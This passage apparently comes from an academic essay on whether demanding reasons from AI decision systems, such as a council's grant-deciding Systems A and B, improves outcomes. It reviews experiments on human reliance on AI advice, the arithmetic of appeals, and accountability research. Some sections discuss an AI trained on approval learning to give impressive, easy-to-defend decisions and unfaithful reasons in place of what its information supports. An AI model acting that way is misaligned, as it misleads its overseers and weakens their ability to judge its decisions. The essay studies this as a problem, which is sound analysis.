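The executor's word isn't enough to satisfy Lazar's demand that executors decide for the right reasons, or the European Court of Justice's requirement that people learn which principles an organisation actually applied. A council could meet both by having ordinary software apply the income rule, so that the stated reason produces the refusal. For the parts of a decision that still depend on a model, it would need evidence from rerunning the model. Waldron's requirement that agents give the account themselves is the weakest of the three,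 since an independent investigator with access to the system could often give a better account.

Decisions that weigh one value against another are still the hardest, because nobody can write the rule into ordinary software and the models' explanations predict so little. The council could still treat the principle in System B's letter as a commitment. If the letter says that hardship outweighs heritage, an officer could edit the file to make the family slightly poorer or the building slightly less historic, then check that the system doesn't become less likely to favor the family. If it does, the council has grounds to reopen the case, even if it never finds out what caused the original decision.

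## Whether demanding reasons makes decisions better or worse

Even if an executor's reasons only partly describe how it reached its decisions, demanding them could be worthwhile if doing so improves the decisions. In that case, someone who cares only about results should want reasons too, and the outcome-based and procedural views would often recommend the same system.

### People between the output and the decision

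Buijsman argues that demanding reasons often makes decisions better. Defenders of opaque systems compare AI systems by their accuracy, but when the stakes are high, a person usually reads the output and makes the final decision, so the quality of that decision depends on how well the person uses the system. An officer reviewing an application, for example, can ignore good advice (under-reliance) or accept bad advice (over-reliance). Buijsman thinks explanations could reduce both problems. If the officer can see that the system relied on sensible features, she can more easily accept its advice over her own judgment, and if it relied on features that make no sense, she can catch the mistake with less work.

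Buijsman also argues that institutions improve by finding out why they went wrong. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and anybody could guess the cause from the colour and shape. Most mistakes are harder to diagnose, and an explanation might show engineers what to fix. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers can do little to a neural network except retrain it, although research on the internals of networks shows some promise.

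He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better final decisions despite these problems, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. His case therefore depends on what happens when people work with AI systems, and two of the experiments he cites support it less well than he suggests.

### Ignoring good advice

In the first experiment, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's verdict. Buijsman reports that the system was 86% accurate, but people's accuracy was 55.5% without its advice and 53.9% with it. He attributes this to stubbornness, since people kept their first answer in 72% of their disagreements with the system.

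But 86% was the system's overall accuracy. The researchers wanted to study bad advice as well as good, so they chose reviews on which the system was right exactly half the time. Anyone who followed all its advice would have scored 50%, so stubbornness can't explain the result. The 72% figure also covers only cases where the person was right and the system wrong, so keeping the first answer was correct.

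The experiment is more informative about whether people could tell good advice from bad. They were almost as likely to take bad advice as good. They switched to the system's answer 29.6% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 28.1% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

A second group also saw which words in each review had influenced the system. They switched 38.9% of the time when the advice was right and 30.6% when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed significantly (p = 0.02), although their final scores did not. So the study provides some direct evidence that explanations help, which supports Buijsman, although he doesn't mention it. But the study is weak evidence about what happens when advice is usually right.

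Ignoring advice that is usually right can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose the council's officers, who are right 90% of the time, see System A's verdicts in 10,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent of the system's, System A is right in 980 of their 1,160 disagreements. If the officers keep their own answer in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, they make 686 mistakes by ignoring good advice and 54 by accepting bad advice. Adding the 20 cases that both get wrong makes 760 mistakes, so the officers' decisions are 92.4% accurate. Copying the system, which is 98% accurate, would have led to only 200 mistakes.

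### Falling asleep at the wheel

The second experiment is about over-reliance. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good enough at maths to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. They knew roughly how accurate their system was.

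Buijsman reports that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with the 75% system. This is true of the averages, but the gap was small. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time, those with the 85% system about 74.4% and those with the 75% system about 75.4%. The one-point gap between the two systems could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

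The evidence about effort is clearer. Recruiters using the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters working alone, while those using the 85% system spent no longer. Dell'Acqua concludes that very good advice makes people stop paying attention and that an organisation might sometimes get better results from a worse system.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They accepted only about three-quarters, and overriding the rest lowered their accuracy by more than ten points. Even recruiters whose system was almost never wrong were right only about 85% of the time. Collins suggests removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy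 would replicate, because the two groups' conditions differed so little and the result on the second measure was only just statistically significant. He adds that the instructions described the better system more favourably as well as giving it a higher accuracy figure, so it is unclear which of these affected the recruiters.

Collins's suggestion is a problem for Buijsman. If an officer makes the system's decisions worse, the council could remove her from the process instead of giving her explanations. Removing her would leave only Buijsman's second argument, about correcting mistakes over time. European law often requires human involvement, so the council may not be able to remove her, but that requirement would then need a justification other than accuracy.

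Buijsman's basic premise still holds, because a system's accuracy doesn't determine how well people will do with it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, which asked questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability with human help, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. The agents stated how confident they were in each verdict, so the second agent's confidence may have been a better guide to its mistakes. If so, well-calibrated confidence scores served some of the purpose that Buijsman intends for explanations.

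### Explanations and evidence

Neither group of recruiters saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have kept them attentive. Buijsman concedes that in most studies, showing people the important features or a counterfactual does little to improve their performance. He points out that people in these studies usually became no better at predicting what the system would do, and infers that the explanations had not made them understand it. This inference is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test, because whenever an explanation didn't help, he could say that it hadn't really explained the system.

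He also has some positive evidence. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed explanations to make a particular answer easier to check. In another study, by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and others answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and still did after Spatola made it less accurate.

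Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI system's output help people. Their fact-checking system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, focusing on 280 sentences about which the system was least confident. The system was right on 60.5% of these, while people working without help were right on 69.3%.

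People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people, at 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant improvement. When people also saw the system's reasoning and verdicts, they did better on sentences the system had judged correctly but worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The quotations alone helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Combining the system's verdicts on the easier sentences with the judgements of people who had seen the quotations raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the system alone.

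By a later round, the same pool of people had improved at the task, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the system's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that tested its explanations once, on beginners, might keep using them long after they became harmful.

Other work suggests something similar. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system also used its explanations more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the system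 less. These correlations are small and don't show which came first.

Evidence doesn't always help, though. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same system. The system's answers were right 75% of the time. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so even after hours of research, neither group was more accurate than someone who copied every answer. After their research, people were also more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones.

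In another of the paper's experiments, 192 people questioned a language model about similar problems. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Some first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it fits a general tendency for people who hear one side from a system they expect to be right to find reasons to agree with it.

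If the council keeps officers in the process, it should therefore be careful about what System B shows them. An argument that ends in "refuse" could make an officer more likely to refuse whether or not the system is right. A payslip with the relevant figure marked, or a photograph of the roof, gives her something to judge for herself. She would still see part of the grounds for the decision, since these include the facts behind it. These experiments more strongly support the procedural demand to see the facts than the demand to hear the executor's reasoning.

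### Counting errors with appeals

Reasons can also improve decisions after an officer has made them, by helping people to appeal. Suppose an executor makes *N* decisions with accuracy *a*. Appeals correct a share *c* of its errors, but they also wrongly reverse a share *w* of its right decisions. The number of errors that remain is:

errors = *N*[(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *aw*]

The first part represents the errors that appeals fail to correct, and the second represents the new errors they create. *w* is the share of all right decisions, appealed or not, that the appeals office reverses. If one in ten right decisions is appealed and the office reverses one in twenty of those, *w* is 0.005.

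System A without appeals makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. System B makes 500 before appeals. If appeals correct 70% of them, 150 remain. If the appeals office also wrongly reverses one right decision in 200 (*w* = 0.005), it adds another 47.5, for a total of 197.5, slightly fewer than System A's. If it wrongly reverses one in 100 (*w* = 0.01), the total is 245, and System A is clearly better. The comparison therefore depends on which rate is correct, and few councils would know.

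A 70% correction rate is also optimistic. If half of the errors are wrongful payments, which nobody appeals, then appeals can correct at most 50% of errors, leaving System B with at least 250. To correct more, the council would have to look for wrongful payments itself.

The council could also have an office reconsider System A's refusals on appeal, even though System A gives no reasons. The table compares the possibilities.

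| Arrangement | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right decisions reversed (*w*) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, no appeals | – | – | 200 |
| System B with appeals | 70% | 0.5% | 197.5 |
| System B with appeals | 70% | 1% | 245 |
| System A with appeals | 70% | 0.5% | 109 |
| System A with appeals | 70% | 1% | 158 |
| System A with appeals | 25% | 0.5% | 199 |

If appeals worked equally well for both systems, System A would clearly be more accurate after appeals. System B can be more accurate only if its stated reasons make appeals much more effective. When *w* is 0.5% for both systems, they are about equally accurate if appeals correct 70% of System B's errors and only 25% of System A's.

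Whether reasons make that much difference depends on the kind of error. An appeal corrects a mistake only if someone suspects the mistake, takes the trouble to appeal and produces evidence that convinces the office. If 80% of System B's errors led to an appeal and 87.5% of those appeals succeeded, 70% of the errors would be corrected, as in the table. If people who received only the word "refused" appealed against half of the errors and won half of those appeals, 25% would be corrected.

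The gap would be much smaller for some mistakes. Owen only needed to see his file to discover his neighbour's roof repair in it. But he might never have hired the roofer who found his rotten rafters if he hadn't known that the refusal depended on the condition of the roof. If the system misapplied a rule, an applicant who didn't know which rule it had used would have very little to argue with. Publishing the criteria and showing applicants their files would therefore close part of the gap, even if the executor gave no reasons.

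Reasons also affect *w*, in either direction. An applicant who learns that her income is £6,000 over the limit will probably not appeal, so the office has one fewer chance to reverse a correct decision. But people can also learn from the reasons what to argue, and some who were correctly refused will argue it well enough to win.

As the executor becomes more accurate, it gets harder for appeals to reduce the total number of errors. They do so only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*, which means that *c*/*w* must be larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). The ratio *c*/*w* must therefore be more than 19 for System B, 49 for System A, and 999 for a system that is right 99.9% of the time. An appeals office that corrected 70% of that last system's errors would still increase the total unless it wrongly reversed fewer than about seven in every 10,000 right decisions. To achieve this, the office would probably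 have to reverse decisions only on strong new evidence, such as a correction to the file.

This counts every error equally. Wrongly refusing a grant may hurt a family much more than wrongly paying one hurts the council, so a council could accept more errors in total if fewer of them were wrongful refusals. An appeal may also have value as a chance to be heard, which no error count includes.

### People who must answer for their methods

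In 1996 the psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported two experiments on people making probability judgements. People who expected to explain how they had reached their judgements made better use of the information they were given. Those who expected to answer only for their results did not improve, and their judgements became noisier.

A plausible reason is that pressure to be right doesn't help people work out how. Having to explain their method makes them think about it, whereas answering only for the result may just make them worry more.

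A larger study had a different result. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported on a forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Some forecasters were held accountable for their reasoning, some for the accuracy of their forecasts, some for both and some for neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

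The studies may be compatible, because the forecasters could learn from their results. Over ten months, they made many predictions and found out how many came true, so accountability for results rewarded whatever methods worked, including ones that nobody had thought to recommend. A person making a single set of judgements in a laboratory has much less opportunity to learn in this way.

Accountability for reasoning had one clear advantage in the tournament, which was that forecasters shared knowledge more effectively and their readers became more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both reasoning and results were more accurate than those who answered only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for results. An organisation that judges its staff only on results may therefore get good decisions from each of them, but they may learn little from one another.

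For the council, this suggests judging predictions about roofs mainly by results, at least where officers can find out what happened. But later events won't show whether an executor weighed hardship against heritage correctly, so the council can hold it to account for those decisions only by looking at how it made them.

The effect of demanding reasons also depends on the audience. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and found that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. One is that people don't know their audience's views. If they do, they tend to adopt those views instead of thinking the question through. A language model trained on people's approval can usually predict very well what its audience wants to hear.

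### When watching the agent makes it conform

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, a 2005 paper by the economist Andrea Prat, showed that watching an agent more closely can make a principal worse off even if watching costs nothing. Prat distinguishes information about the consequences of an agent's action from information about the action itself. A principal who sees only the consequences rewards the agent for being right, but one who also sees the action may unintentionally reward the agent for doing what a capable agent is expected to do.

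Suppose, for example, that half the roofs in a town contain hidden rot. Able surveyors, who make up 40% of the total, always find it, and the rest never do. A surveyor doesn't know which kind he is and wants the council to think he is able. He inspects one roof and reports "rotten" or "sound", and the council later learns whether the roof was rotten.

First suppose the council sees only whether each surveyor was right. A surveyor does best by reporting what he found. The able ones are always right, and the others are right only when the roof is sound, which is half the time, so 70% of the reports are correct.

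Now suppose the council also sees what each surveyor reported. A surveyor who has found no rot knows there is a 62.5% chance that the roof is sound. If he says "sound" and is right, the council still thinks there is a 40% chance that he is able, because both kinds of surveyor call a sound roof sound. If he is wrong, the council knows he isn't able. So if he reports honestly, the council will on average think there is a 25% chance that he is able.

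If he says "rotten" instead, he has a 37.5% chance of being right. If he is right, the council will be certain that he is able, because among honest surveyors only the able ones find rot. The council's confidence in him therefore averages at least 37.5% if he bluffs, which is better for him than honesty. Once some surveyors bluff, the others gain by doing the same, until every surveyor reports rot in every roof. Only half the reports are then correct, and because they are all the same, the council can no longer tell which surveyors are able. Prat identified both harms, that decisions get worse and that the principal learns less about the agent.

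Prat's agent could act on everything it knows but chooses not to because of how the action would look. Cordasco and Véliz worried about a different problem, that a surveyor might be unable to put her knowledge into words that others can check.

Training can give an AI system an incentive similar to that of a person protecting a career. If a developer rewards System B for decisions and reasons that councillors find impressive, the system may learn to make the decisions that are easiest to defend, even when its information favours different ones. The company that sells System B has a commercial reason to encourage this, because it wants the council to renew the contract.

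Prat's result assumes an agent that cares only about its reputation, so it doesn't show that principals should generally avoid watching their agents. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that, in economic models where the main danger is laziness, any further information about the agent's effort helps the principal write a better contract. A real executor may present a council with both problems, and watching it more closely would reduce laziness but worsen the problems caused by its concern for reputation.

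Prat also found that the two kinds of information are complements, so seeing an agent's actions is more useful when the principal can also see their consequences. This is awkward for the procedural view, because overseers have the most reason to ask for an executor's reasoning when they can't check results, which is also when they are least able to catch an executor that merely reasons the way they expect.

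The council in the example would do better to require a photograph of any rot than to ignore the reports. A surveyor who had found no rot could not then bluff, so 70% of the reports would again be correct. Where a roof was rotten, the council would also learn whether its surveyor was able. The requirement works because rot is easy to photograph, but it would prevent an able surveyor from reporting rot if their only evidence was a feeling about the roof.

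### A decision that a person can explain

Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily the AI system that helped them make it. This avoids much of the difficulty by changing what the system does. Organisations should therefore avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as one that displays "refuse" to an officer, and use AI for other parts of the work.

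He gives three examples. The first is an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes a diagnosis and can explain it using the test results. The second is a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, in which a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and women went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This took less of the radiologists' time than the usual two radiologists per scan, and found more cancers. The third is a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically. It sends the rest to an employee, who decides without seeing the system's assessment and can explain any rejection.

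The council could easily copy the insurer's arrangement. Suppose half of its 10,000 applicants qualify and System A's 200 mistakes divide equally between wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. System A pays the 5,000 applicants it would accept, and officers decide the other 5,000 cases afresh with 90% accuracy. The officers pay 90 of the 100 families that System A would have wrongly refused, and every refused family can talk to someone who knows why. But the officers also wrongly pay 490 of the 4,900 families that System A would have correctly refused. Together with System A's 100 wrongful payments and the 10 remaining wrongful refusals, that makes 600 mistakes instead of 200.

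Officers would probably do better than 90% on simple refusals, such as those based on the income limit. If they were right 99% of the time, total errors would fall to 150. In general, the arrangement reduces total errors only if officers are more accurate than the system on the cases they take over. Jain and colleagues found such cases by picking those where their system's confidence was lowest, and a council could do the same.

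If the system became far more capable than the officers, there would be fewer such cases. If System A were right 99.9% of the time, it would make ten mistakes a year. Sending its refusals to officers who were right 90% of the time would raise the total to about 505. Similarly, *Confirmation bias* reanalyses an earlier oversight experiment with more hopeful results and concludes that people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

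The sepsis and screening examples should hold up better, because the system finds the evidence and people judge it. People can often recognise good evidence that they could never have found themselves. For example, a much more capable System A might detect from thousands of past repairs that a certain kind of house tends to develop rot behind the chimney, and direct the surveyor to look there. When she finds the rot, she can explain the grant completely without knowing how the system chose where to look. Her explanation will also be faithful, because the rot persuaded her.

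However, a system that chooses what people look at also influences what they decide. If it never suggests inspecting the houses by the river, no surveyor will find their rotten rafters. Even if a surveyor honestly explained every grant she made, nobody would have to explain why the houses she never inspected got none. The Swedish screening arrangement prevents this because the radiologist also examines every scan. The council could get some of the same protection by sending surveyors to a random sample of houses that the system didn't suggest.

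The proposal works least well when the system is better than people at judging evidence, rather than at finding it. A future system might predict which roofs will fail by combining hundreds of weak signs, none of which would persuade a surveyor. She could copy its prediction and write a plausible justification afterwards, which would bring back the problem of unfaithful reasons. Or she could decide for herself and lose most of the benefit of having the system. Buijsman would presumably choose the second option when the decision seriously affects someone, but then some people will lose their roofs because whoever decides must be able to explain the decision.

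A choice between roofs and boilers would be easier to explain. A much more capable system could tell the councillors how many families each budget would leave without heating and how many roofs would probably collapse. They would have to rely on its forecasts, but they could explain in their own words why they put heating first.
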